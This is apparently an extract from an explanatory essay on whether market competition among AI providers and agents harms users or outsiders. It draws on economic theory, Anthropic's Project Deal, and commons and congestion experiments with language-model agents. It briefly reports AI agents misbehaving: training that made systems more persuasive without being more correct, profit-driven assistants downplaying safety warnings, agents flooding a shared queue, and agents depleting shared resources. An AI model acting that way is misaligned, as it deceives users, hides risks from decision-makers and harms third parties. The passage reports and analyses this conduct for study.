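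Suppose six in ten patients need drug A, and the doctor can't tell which ones. Without a competitor, provider A would do best by recommending drug A every time, which would earn it an average of 12 points per patient, compared with 11.2 for honest advice. The doctor would average 6. Provider B averages 0 while the doctor uses provider A. If provider B offers honest advice, the doctor switches to it and averages 10, and provider B averages 8.8. Provider A's slanted advice therefore cannot last. Once both providers are honest, neither gains by slanting its advice, because the doctor would use the other one.

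The general proof follows the same logic. Whenever the user does worse than she would with honest advice, the weighted average of the providers' payoffs is lower too, so at least one provider would gain by being honest. In a Nash equilibrium no provider would gain by switching, so the user must do at least as well as she would with honest advice. If the weighted average matches her payoff only to within ε, she may fall short of that benchmark by up to 2ε, because the average can be off by ε both in equilibrium and under honest advice.

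The biases can differ in strength. If provider B gained or lost only 2 points instead of 6, a weight of one quarter on provider A and three quarters on provider B would balance them. The user doesn't need to know the weights, as long as some set of weights balances the biases.

The result depends on strong assumptions about behaviour. It assumes that providers fix how their models will behave in advance, as a company does when it releases a trained model. It also assumes that the user knows how each model behaves and draws the right conclusions from its advice, and that the providers reach an equilibrium, although finding one can be computationally hard. If the user consults every model, the basic proof also requires that a single honest model could lead her to the best decision. This isn't required if she tries the models and then relies on the best one. Collina and colleagues also give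 a looser guarantee for users who sometimes choose a second-best option.

Advisers with opposite biases give the person they advise the full benefit of their rivalry only if they respond to each other. In the paper's example, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The lawyers' scores add up to the judge's, but each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor gives no information, because a judge who knows nothing will convict. The defence lawyer presents every innocent client as innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, the largest share at which the judge will still acquit. The judge averages 5/3 instead of the possible 2.

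### How well the condition holds in tests

Collina and colleagues also checked whether a mixture of imperfect models can match a person's preferences better than any single model. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios using one prompt, to represent the user, and then using 100 rewordings of it, to represent imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted mixture had about 52% less error than the best single version. For film recommendations, where real people's average ratings represented the user, the reduction was 71% to 75%. Simple averaging did much worse than the weighted mixture, and on films it did worse than the best single version. The models' opinions on real survey questions also matched people's answers better when mixed.

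The moral test was fairly easy, since the "user" was the same model as the AIs. All the tests also measure average error, while the theorem requires a limit on the worst error. They check only whether a good mixture exists, not whether competition makes providers behave as if they had adopted it.

A further set of simulations tested competition directly, using tables of preferences with five or six providers. Each provider in turn could change its advice whenever it would profit by winning the user over. The user's result was always at least as good as the theorem's lower limit, and often much better. In most cases, going from one provider to two was enough to make a large difference. However, these providers were calculations rather than AI models deciding what to say.

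### Biases that every provider shares

If the maker of drug A sponsors both providers in the doctor's example, both have provider A's scores. Each earns 12 points per patient by always recommending drug A and 11.2 by giving honest advice. Neither gains by becoming honest, so both can go on recommending drug A, and the doctor stays at 6 points instead of 10. Adding more providers with the same sponsor would not change this.

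Every weighted average of the providers' scores is now 6 points too high when the doctor prescribes drug A and 6 too low when the doctor prescribes drug B. So ε is 6, and the guarantee falls to 10 − 12 = −2 points, which makes it worthless. Honesty by both providers is also an equilibrium, because a provider that slanted its advice would lose the doctor as a customer, but both earn more when both slant. A single provider with the opposite bias would restore the guarantee, no matter how many others shared the first bias.

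Collina and colleagues give a reason to expect the condition to hold even without deliberately opposed biases. If every developer aims for the user's interests and errs in a random direction, the errors should cancel out across many models. They calculate that for a decision with 10 options and 10 possible states of the world, 415 models would be enough to give a 95% chance that their simple average is within 0.1 of the user's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer might be enough, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

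The calculation also assumes that the models' errors are independent and average out to zero. Copies of one model make the same errors, so a market full of them counts as one provider. Different companies' models may also share errors if the companies train them in similar ways. For example, training on human feedback has made AI systems better at convincing people they were right without making them right more often. If every company's training has that effect, averaging across companies will not remove it.

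### Many users

A provider usually serves many people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to this case. The result depends heavily on whether providers can offer each user a different model, such as a chatbot that remembers its user, or must offer everyone the same one, such as a model that anyone can download.

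In a simplified version of one of their examples, two mining firms want to know which of many plots contains gold. Without good information, each will stay at home. Two AI providers both know the answer. Provider 1 gains 1 point if firm 1 digs in the right place and 2 points if firm 2 stays at home. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the firms reversed.

If the providers must tell everyone the same thing, neither reveals the location. When both keep quiet, both firms stay at home and each provider gains 2 points. A provider that revealed the location would gain only 1, since both firms would dig. If the providers can speak to each firm separately, provider 1 can tell firm 1 alone and gain 3 points, and provider 2 has the same incentive to tell firm 2. Both firms then find the gold, and each provider gains 1 point instead of 2. The providers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the firms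 benefit from it, just as the drinkers benefited when the vending-machine owners undercut each other.

More generally, the researchers proved that with personalised models every user gets close to what a perfectly aligned model could give them using information that the providers share. This holds if each provider's interests split into separate parts for each user, and a weighted combination of those parts matches the user's interests. A new user with unusual preferences doesn't affect the guarantee for existing users. With one model for everyone, guaranteeing good results takes stricter conditions, and a new user can undo that guarantee.

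Another analysis of survey data treated demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Adding models improved the fit more for some groups than for others. Among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were consistently the hardest to match. The models only answered survey questions, so the data can't show how they would behave when competing for those groups.

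Personalised advice also makes it harder to see how a provider treats other people. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that users can judge how good each model is for them, but in practice they may not be able to.

### When one side has the better agent

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), participants who had a worse AI agent mostly did not seem to notice. Anthropic set up a week-long classified-ads market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office, each with a budget of $100. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an AI agent then negotiated for them without consulting them again. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees afterwards exchanged the actual goods.

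Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, but only the deals in one copy were real. In two copies, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, and nobody was told which agent they had.

People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose which deals to make, so part of the gap may come from Opus finding better opportunities.

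A higher price by itself only changes how buyer and seller split the surplus, so a market can satisfy the first welfare theorem while people with weaker agents consistently get the smaller share. Telling agents to bargain hard did not make up the difference, because they did not sell more items or pay less when buying, and their higher selling prices came almost entirely from higher asking prices.

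Participants rated each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 as fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be due to chance, but the sample was also too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, in a market that Anthropic had not made especially competitive.

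The agents could also misjudge what people wanted. One bought an employee a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned. The agent may have judged it a good deal, but it was of little use to the employee.

In Collina and colleagues' theorem, a provider has a reason to be honest because the user would otherwise choose a rival. That reason weakens if users can't tell which provider serves them better. The employees in Project Deal had an unusually good chance to tell, because the survey showed them their results from all four markets side by side, while an ordinary customer would see results from only one.

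## Costs that fall on people outside the deal

The first welfare theorem assumes that trades cause no externalities, which are costs to outsiders that prices don't reflect. People who expect competition to corrupt AI agents often have such costs in mind. Just as a factory can undercut its rivals by polluting, an AI agent might win sales by harming people who never dealt with it. Whether the comparison holds depends on who is harmed and how.

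### Smoke, rabbits and cattle

Pigou gave the classic account in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. One person, A, provides a paid service to another, B, and in doing so also helps or harms other people. A cannot make the people who benefit pay, and the people who are harmed cannot make A compensate them. Smoke from a factory damages nearby buildings, dirties washing and forces people to spend more on artificial light, but none of these costs appear in the factory's accounts. The factory therefore produces more than it would if it had to pay for the damage.

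Pigou also described a landowner who keeps game and whose rabbits overrun a neighbour's land. The neighbour normally bears that cost without compensation. But if the neighbour is the landowner's tenant, the rent can be lower to make up for the damage. The damage is then no longer an externality, because a price reflects it.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that when A harms B, restraining A also harms A, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm rather than simply to restrain A. In his main example, a cattle-raiser's steers stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy $3 of crops a year and three destroy $6, so the third costs the farmer $3. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, the third steer is worth keeping only if it brings in more than $3 after other costs. If the law doesn't, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the third steer removed,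 and a cattle-raiser who keeps it gives up that money. In both cases, the third steer stays only if it is worth more than the crops it destroys.

The argument assumes that bargaining costs nothing. A smoky factory may have thousands of neighbours, and few of them would gain enough from cleaner air to organise a deal. AI agents might bargain more cheaply than people do, but that would not help anyone without an agent in the negotiation.

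### Losing a customer to a cheaper rival

Competition also hurts sellers who lose business, but this is a different kind of harm. Suppose the two vending-machine owners each charge £3 and make a profit of £100 a day, and then A cuts its price to £2.50. A's daily profit rises by £50 and B's falls by £100. The 100 customers save 50p each, or £50 in total, so the price cut has only moved £100 a day from B to A and the customers. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, meaning an effect that works only through prices.

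Pigou rejected the argument that railways should compensate the canals whose business they took, because customers gain whatever the old producers lose through lower prices. If lost business counted as a social cost, every successful competitor would look harmful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that orders supplies, and counts as externalities both the revenue a rival may lose and, if the product matters for safety, the change in risk to workers. But the rival's lost sale is offset by another seller's gain, while a worker's injury has no such offset.

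Price effects can still be unfair. When city-dwellers buy second homes in a village, they may push prices beyond what young people there can pay, and the money goes to whoever owned the houses.

McDonald (2013) recounts in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* that Pigou did not always separate price effects from real costs. In 1912 Pigou claimed that competitive industries with rising costs produce too much. The economist Allyn Young replied that when a growing industry pushes up rents, the higher rents go to landowners and use up no resources. Pigou accepted this in 1920 but still made the claim for industries in which extra inputs yield less and less. His example was two roads to the same place, where moving a few carts off the crowded road would save the remaining drivers a lot of trouble.

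Each cart on the crowded road slows the others, which is a real cost. Knight (1924), in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost*, replied that a private owner of the road would charge enough to keep traffic at the best level. The waste arises because nobody owns the road, so it does not show that competitive industries in general produce too much. Pigou dropped the example from later editions, and transport economists revived it in the 1950s to study congestion.

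### One game, two readings

The same equations can describe a ruined pasture or a healthy market. Suppose each of n players chooses a number of units, x, and earns x(12 − X), where X is the total chosen by all players. When one player chooses more units, every unit earns less, including those of the other players.

If the other players' choices add up to Y, a player who picks x earns x(12 − Y − x), which is highest when x = (12 − Y)/2. If five players all choose the same number, Y is 4x, so x = (12 − 4x)/2 and x = 2. This is a Nash equilibrium because no player gains by changing alone. A player who picks 1 or 3 while the others stay at 2 earns 3 instead of 4. The total is 10 and the five players earn 20 together, but they could have earned 36 by keeping the total to 6.

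Suppose the players are herders who share a pasture. Each animal yields £(12 − X), where X is the total number of animals, because more animals mean less grass for each. Together the herders keep ten animals and earn £20, but six animals would have earned them £36. Nobody else gains the £16 they lose. This is the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource overuse it because each bears only part of the cost.

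Suppose the players are firms that each sell x units, have no costs and face a market price of £(12 − X). They sell ten units at £2 and earn £20, just as the herders did. But the keenest buyer would have paid almost £12 and the least keen only £2, so buyers gain £5 per unit on average, or £50 in total. The total surplus is £70. The maximum is £72, which would require the firms to sell 12 units and charge nothing. A cartel that sold only six units would earn the maximum of £36, but buyers would gain only £18 and the total surplus would fall to £54.

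| Players | Total X | Players earn | Buyers gain (market only) | Total surplus (market only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | £36 | £18 | £54 |
| 2 | 8 | £32 | £32 | £64 |
| 5 | 10 | £20 | £50 | £70 |
| 11 | 11 | £11 | £60.50 | £71.50 |

Adding players makes the herders poorer as a group but the market more efficient. If one of the five players adds an eleventh unit, that player loses £1 and the other four lose £8 between them. On the pasture, that £9 is a net loss. In the market, buyers gain £10.50 from the lower price, so total surplus rises by £1.50.

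Counting the effects on a third group of people could reverse the conclusion again. Suppose making each unit causes £6 of smoke damage to the firms' neighbours. Ten units then cause £60 of damage, which leaves £10 of the £70 surplus. The cartel's six units cause £36 of damage and leave a surplus of £18, so the overall result would be better under the cartel than under competition.

The equations therefore don't show whether competition is harmful, because that depends on how it affects people outside the game. Suppose an experiment finds that competing AI agents earned less than they could have by cooperating. Their lower earnings are bad if the agents are like the herders and may be good if they are like the firms, but the scores alone don't show which case applies.

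### The same damage from a single agent

An agent with no rivals can do the same damage as the five herders. Suppose one person owns the whole pasture and has an AI agent manage it. She wants the highest total yield, which takes six animals, but she tells the agent to keep as many animals as possible, provided that each yields at least £2. The agent keeps ten, and she gets £20 instead of £36. If she had bought the pasture from the five herders and managed it herself, the overgrazing would have stopped, but the agent will go on overgrazing until she changes its instructions.

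*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such instructions to incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify what a worker should do and be paid in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting is costly, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Developers face similar limits when they write a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's actions.

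"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" gives the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot earns points for moving boxes and loses none for breaking things, so it ignores the vase. A person whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, because law, reputation and manners fill the gaps in human contracts.

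Whether the broken vase is an external cost depends on who owns it. If it belongs to the robot's owner, the person who set the goal bears the damage, and a more complete goal would have prevented it. If it belongs to a visitor, even a goal that captured everything the owner wants would protect it only if the owner cares about the visitor's property or has to pay for the damage. Pigou made a similar distinction. A tenant whose lease does not mention the condition of the land may exhaust it before leaving, and the landlord can prevent this with a better lease. But a better contract between a factory and its customers would not help the neighbours, because they are not part of it.

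Rewarding only some of what matters can be worse than rewarding none of it. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1991 for jobs in which some tasks are easier to measure than others. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores draws them away from teaching things that tests miss, such as creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. In another example, from 1994, paying a garage's mechanics per repair encourages them to recommend repairs that customers don't need.

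The same can happen when an owner leaves a goal out of an agent's instructions. Suppose an agent has ten hours a week to divide between restocking vending machines, which its owner measures, and cleaning them, which she doesn't. If it works only for the measured result, it spends all ten hours restocking, and giving it twenty hours would not make the machines any cleaner. A fixed salary works for teachers partly because they have their own reasons to teach well. Whether an AI agent would clean without a reward depends on its earlier training.

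Agents built on language models know far more than the box-moving robot about what people value, but a narrow goal can still affect them. Although the financial assistants in So's study had no competitors, an instruction to maximise profit made them less likely to recommend telling the board about warning signs such as rising accidents. If a real company ignored such a warning, the injured workers would bear much of the cost. The incomplete objective would then create an external cost without any rivalry between agents.

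### Lakes and energy reserves

Most experiments in which AI agents share a resource are more like a shared pasture than a polluting factory. They have no buyers or prices, and the agents that overuse the resource also lose out when it runs out.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that many of these experiments build on. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but die out if fewer than 5 tons are left. Each agent can therefore catch 10 tons every month without shrinking the stock. The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the shared resource going for the full 12 months in only 53.3% of runs. Several smaller models never got past the first month. Agents that emptied the lake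 in that month caught 20 tons each on average, while catching 10 tons a month would have given each of them 120 tons over the year.

Even a selfish agent that wanted to catch as many fish as possible over the year would have had a reason to hold back. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their actions. Prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource last significantly longer. Letting them talk reduced overuse by 21%. These results suggest that poor foresight caused at least part of the damage, and a single agent with poor foresight could empty a lake alone.

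GovSim also has a version with sheep on a pasture and one with factories that pollute a river, and all three versions use equivalent arithmetic. The pollution version models only the factory owners, who need clean water for their own production, so it has no outsiders like the people who breathe Pigou's factory smoke.

Newer models also acted short-sightedly. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve that refills fastest when half full. They told each agent to keep its own electricity supply going, and the agents couldn't communicate. Together the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve each round. Groups of GPT, Gemini and Grok agents all preserved the reserve when it could replace at least that much, but they all overdrew it when it could replace at most 9.2 kilowatt-hours, even though they could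 have cut some of their demand or put more of their daytime surplus into the reserve.

The researchers also calculated what agents would do if each cared only about its own supply. Patient agents would have preserved the reserve, while those that cared less about later rounds would have drained it, much as the language models did. Self-interest alone therefore does not explain the depletion, which also left the agents that caused it short of energy.

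Agents can also hold back from overusing a shared resource when overuse would earn them more. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes a game in which four agents draw on a shared pool. Taking $3 from it earns an agent $1 but reduces every agent's payout that round by 75 cents, so the taker comes out 25 cents ahead and the other three lose $2.25 between them. Among six of the models tested, five kept the pool going in every run. When one agent could move last and take everything that was left, four of the six never kept it going to the end, including GPT-5, which had succeeded every time with equal agents. The large drop came from giving one agent the power to take without the others' consent, which is not a feature of market competition.

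*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), a successor to GovSim, let agents write and vote on binding rules. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round to survive. When there was enough fish for everyone, 52.5% of groups without rules lasted without anyone starving, compared with 75% of groups that could make rules. After correction for the number of comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. When the lake could not feed all five agents, almost no group lasted without a death from starvation, whether or not it could make rules.

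### Crowded queues and roads

Problems with queues and roads usually arise when too many agents want to use the same thing at once. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* described an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

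At 30 requests a second, one program would have needed about 22 hours to send that many, so there were probably many programs, a long run, or both. Anthropic does not give the number of agents, the length of the run, or the number of jobs the system could have handled. The figures show that nearly all the requests were wasted, but not how many jobs they prevented.

Like pollution, each agent's requests burdened others in a way that no price reflected. Otherwise the experiment showed ordinary congestion, because no one was buying or selling and the agents got in one another's way by all using the same limited system. Anthropic attributes the flood of requests to the agents' similarity, since copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of a shared software project the same name.

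Rivalry may also have contributed, because an agent that asks more often might get more jobs accepted. To find out, researchers would have to check whether an agent lost jobs when it asked less often and the others carried on as before. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where the incentive is clear. The agents are in the same position as the herders, because each does better by requesting more computing power, but the server cuts everyone's share if the requests add up to too much.

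Similar agents can also create congestion even when each would do better by choosing differently. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents running on one GPT model choose between two identical roads every day. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on that road, so an even split meant 60 minutes for everyone. When a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. After an added sentence warned that many drivers would see the tip and switch, about 96% of the agents ended up on the same road, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

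With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, so the jam was not a Nash equilibrium. Herders overgraze because each gains by adding animals, but these agents lost time by staying where they were. Agents that looked for the fastest trip would have moved towards an even split, which was also best for the group. Claude and Gemini agents responded to the warning in the same direction but did not lock onto one road.

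Groups did better when their agents differed. When five agents in a group of 20 received a warning and the rest received only the previous day's travel times, travel time averaged 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody received the warning and 95 when everyone did. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) cites a similar result from another experiment, in which a group of agents had to meet a target level of participation. When each agent had a private random number, the group did about as well as if its members had chosen independently, but when all of them had the same identifier, they all made the same choice.

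Mixing different models does not always help, though. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) tested groups of seven agents, built on very small language models, that shared a limited resource. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of them, a mixture of models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than agents that chose at random with the right odds. With more capacity, the mixture did better. Scarcity also mattered in the energy experiment, so a result from a crowded system may not apply to one with spare capacity.

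Ezaki and colleagues also tested all-human groups of 20, which stayed close to an even split with the same tip and warning. When people shared the roads with agents, they increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, trips averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 for the people. If each agent were driving for a user, those users would bear the delay as parties to the deal, because their own agents had served them badly. The people on the emptier road were outsiders, and they got a faster trip without paying for it.

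## Races to the bottom

Rivals in a race to the bottom end up poorer together, as the herders did, because anyone who holds back risks going out of business. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the best-known version of this argument in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Moloch was an ancient god to whom parents were said to sacrifice their children, and Alexander uses the name for systems that everyone hates but nobody can change alone. People who expect competition to corrupt AI agents often rely on an argument like this.

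### A thousand fish farms

One of the essay's fourteen examples comes from Alexander's older *Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which he reposted in 2017 with a note that it no longer fully reflected his views. A thousand companies each own a fish farm on the same lake, and each farm earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand farms wipes out their profits. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every company installs one, each earns $700.

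Then a farmer called Steve turns off his filter. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999, while everyone else drops to $699. The others notice and start to copy him.

| Farms without a filter | A farm with a filter earns | A farm without one earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

A company earns $299 more a month by turning its filter off, whatever the others do. Once more than 300 have done so, even those without filters earn less than they would if everyone used one. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. A voluntary pact doesn't solve it, because a company does best if all the others sign and it stays out. In Alexander's story, the most profitable solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter.

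### What the argument needs

Alexander generalises from cases like this one. Rivals compete for one thing, and a chance arises to get more of it by sacrificing something else. Those who take the chance prosper and the rest die out, until the survivors have no advantage over one another and are worse off than before. This happens only if rivals compete on a single measure, sacrificing something valuable improves their score, those who score badly disappear, and nobody can enforce restraint.

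Firms compete on profit, which depends on many things customers care about, including quality and reliability. AI agents can be judged on a much narrower measure. During reinforcement learning, a model's weights change only in response to its score, and Sakib and colleagues' meme network removed agents based on karma alone. For this part of the argument, a contest can therefore be a better comparison than a market.

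A race to the bottom also requires that competitors gain by making the sacrifice. If a filter cost 90 cents a month, every company would install one, because it would save $1 on its own farm. The harmful posts in the meme network don't meet this condition, because posting them was a poor way to win.

The owners care only about money and copy whoever earns more, so the lake can be ruined without any farm going bankrupt. Bankruptcy matters if some owners care about the lake. Suppose a farm must earn $100 a month to stay open. An owner who keeps the filter on out of conscience can stay open while up to 600 other farms pollute, but has to close if more do. Eventually only polluters remain, even if no owner has changed their mind. This is an example of market selection.

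*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the problem largely goes away if people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. If that means valuing a neighbour's dollar at five cents, it would not be enough on this lake. A filter saves the other 999 owners $999 a month between them, which such an owner would count as about $50, far below the filter's $300 cost. To justify buying the filter, the owner would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents.

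Whether restraint needs an enforcer depends partly on the number of rivals. A company that owned more than 300 of the farms would install filters on all of them, because each filter would save it more than the $300 it cost. Three companies with about 333 farms each would therefore keep the lake clean without any agreement. Repeated dealing could keep both vending-machine owners at £3, but it would be harder to rely on with 1,000 farm owners. Someone would have to notice a $1 drop in earnings, and the other 999 owners could punish Steve only by turning off their own filters, which would ruin them too.

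Alexander's real-world example is the northern cod fishery off Canada. Fishermen could see a collapse coming, but none wanted to fish less while competitors caught what they left. Alexander blames a lack of strict quotas, and says fisheries with government quotas have done much better. But an enforcer can fail if it doesn't know how much restraint is needed. Canada did set quotas for northern cod, but they were too high, partly because its scientists overestimated the stock, and it closed the fishery in 1992.

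### How much slack do rivals have?

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that most of Alexander's fourteen examples have not turned out as the argument predicts. Poisons don't keep ending up in coffee, people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas often cooperate, and most communities get most of their members to contribute. He thinks people who expect the worst are implicitly assuming perfect competition. In a perfectly competitive market, many sellers offer identical products, anyone can enter, and everyone has all the relevant information. Prices fall to the cost of producing one more unit, which leaves sellers no profit to spend on anything else.

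Real competitors usually have some slack, meaning room to do things that don't help them win. The fish farmer with a conscience has slack as long as the farm earns more than the $100 it needs.

One objection is that many of Mowshowitz's examples involve an enforcer. Food regulators and courts help keep poison out of coffee, so its absence doesn't show that competition among growers is gentle. His list shows that many races stop, but it doesn't separate the effect of slack from the effect of rules. Alexander could accept most of the list, since he thinks coordination is the way out of these races.

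Another objection is that competition between rivals can eliminate slack. In *Studies On Slack*, Alexander describes a researcher whose job is reviewed every year. By the first review, a colleague who writes trendy papers has finished five, while the researcher is still in the first stage of a groundbreaking project. No researcher can slow down alone without risking their job. But universities also compete with one another, and a university can give its researchers time by offering tenure, a permanent job. Slack can therefore last when a group sets rules for its members and benefits from good ones, although Alexander doesn't claim that universities always find them.

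Mowshowitz also limits his reply to the present, accepting that pointing to today's good outcomes "won't cut it" against artificial general intelligence or some other very powerful optimiser. Even today's AI agents may have little slack if their owners set tight targets and remove the agents that miss them. But an owner can also give an agent more slack than any firm has, because the agent has no rent to pay and runs for as long as the owner allows.

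### What buyers can see

Alexander also imagines coffee growers who discover a pesticide that increases their yield but makes customers sick. Suppose it saves 50p a bag, and customers who knew about it would pay £2 less. If customers can tell which coffee has the pesticide, a grower who uses it gives up £2 to save 50p, so nobody does. If they can't tell, a grower who uses it can undercut rivals by 10p and still earn 40p more on each bag. The rivals then have to use it too, and competition eventually lowers the price by 50p, for coffee that is worth £2 less to customers.

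Rivals improve a feature when buyers can see it and will pay more than it costs, but cut back on it when buyers can't see it. Equally competitive growers therefore sell clean coffee in the first case and tainted coffee in the second.

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* describes the problem of hidden quality, using second-hand cars as its main example. Suppose half the cars are good, worth £8,000 to their owners and £10,000 to buyers. The other half are bad ("lemons"), worth £2,000 to their owners and £4,000 to buyers. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they will pay at most the average value to them, £7,000. At that price, owners of good cars keep them. Buyers realise that only bad cars are for sale and won't pay more than £4,000. No good cars are sold, even though each sale would have produced a gain of £2,000.

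In this example, the owners of good cars leave the market because they can't prove their cars are good, and this can happen without anyone cheating. Akerlof pointed out that sellers and institutions respond with guarantees, brand names and licences, which give buyers some indication of quality.

Customers who can see a harm may still not switch companies if it falls on someone else. In another of Alexander's examples, a million customers each pay a company called Wanda's Widgets $100 a year. Wanda's does something horrible that offends all of them and earns it an extra $10 million a year. Its competitor charges $150 for the same product, so a boycott costs each customer $50 a year and costs Wanda's only $100 per customer. More than 100,000 people would have to take part to make the horrible act unprofitable. Each of them would be better off leaving the boycott to others, so they have much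 less reason to switch than customers who drink poisoned coffee.

People who buy services from AI agents can see the price, the speed and how polished the result looks. They often can't see whether the agent invented a fact or skipped a check. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the participants with the weaker agent mostly did not seem to notice they were getting worse deals. According to the race argument, competing AI agents will therefore improve what customers notice and let the rest get worse. Experiments such as *Moloch's Bargain* test this prediction directly.

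### Does competition make people behave worse?

In 2004 the economist Andrei Shleifer published a short article, *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, arguing that people often blame greed for conduct that competition helps to spread. His examples include child labour, bribery and companies that manipulate their reported earnings. An employer who hires children has lower costs, so rivals who refuse to do the same lose business. Shleifer was still optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer societies spend more on behaving ethically and on enforcing ethical rules. His article offers examples and reasoning but does not test how often competition spreads such conduct.

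In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) tested whether people are more willing to let a mouse die for money when they trade in a market than when they choose alone. Laboratories had no further use for the mice and would otherwise have killed them. Participants watched a video of mice dying in gas, and some then chose between €10 and saving a mouse's life. Others took part in a market, where a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20. If they agreed, a mouse died. About 46% of people choosing alone took the money, while 72% of sellers in the two-person market were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market, the figure was 76%.

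Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reported that when a coupon was at stake instead of a mouse, sellers gave it up about as often as people choosing alone. The market seemed to affect only moral choices. In a University of Bonn release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk suggested that a market with many traders gives people an excuse: "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will."

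Other economists soon disputed this. Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the results should be read in the opposite way. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, identified a flaw in the comparison. People choosing alone had made one decision, while people in the markets had bargained for ten rounds, and Falk and Szech used the lowest price each seller was willing to accept in any round. Someone with a 10% chance of giving in each round has a 65% chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds.

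Bartling and colleagues had participants make decisions alone or in a market, either once or ten times. Participants chose between splitting 20 Swiss francs with another participant and having the experimenter donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India, which replaced the original choice about saving a mouse. The original comparison, between a single decision made alone and a repeated market, gave the same result as before. But the extra groups showed that repetition, rather than the market, had caused the difference. An experiment that puts AI agents through many competitive rounds also needs a group that repeats the decision without competition, because an agent with more chances to misbehave may do so more often even without a rival.

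For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked 45 research teams to design their own online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then randomly assigned 18,123 people to them. Each experiment had one group that competed and one that did not. In one experiment, participants solved puzzles, reported their own scores and were paid 10p for each correct answer they reported. Those in the competition group also got a 70p bonus if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival. The measure of immoral behaviour was how much people exaggerated their scores.

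On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.085 standard deviations (95% interval 0.022 to 0.147). This would put a typical competitor at about the 47th percentile of the group without competition.

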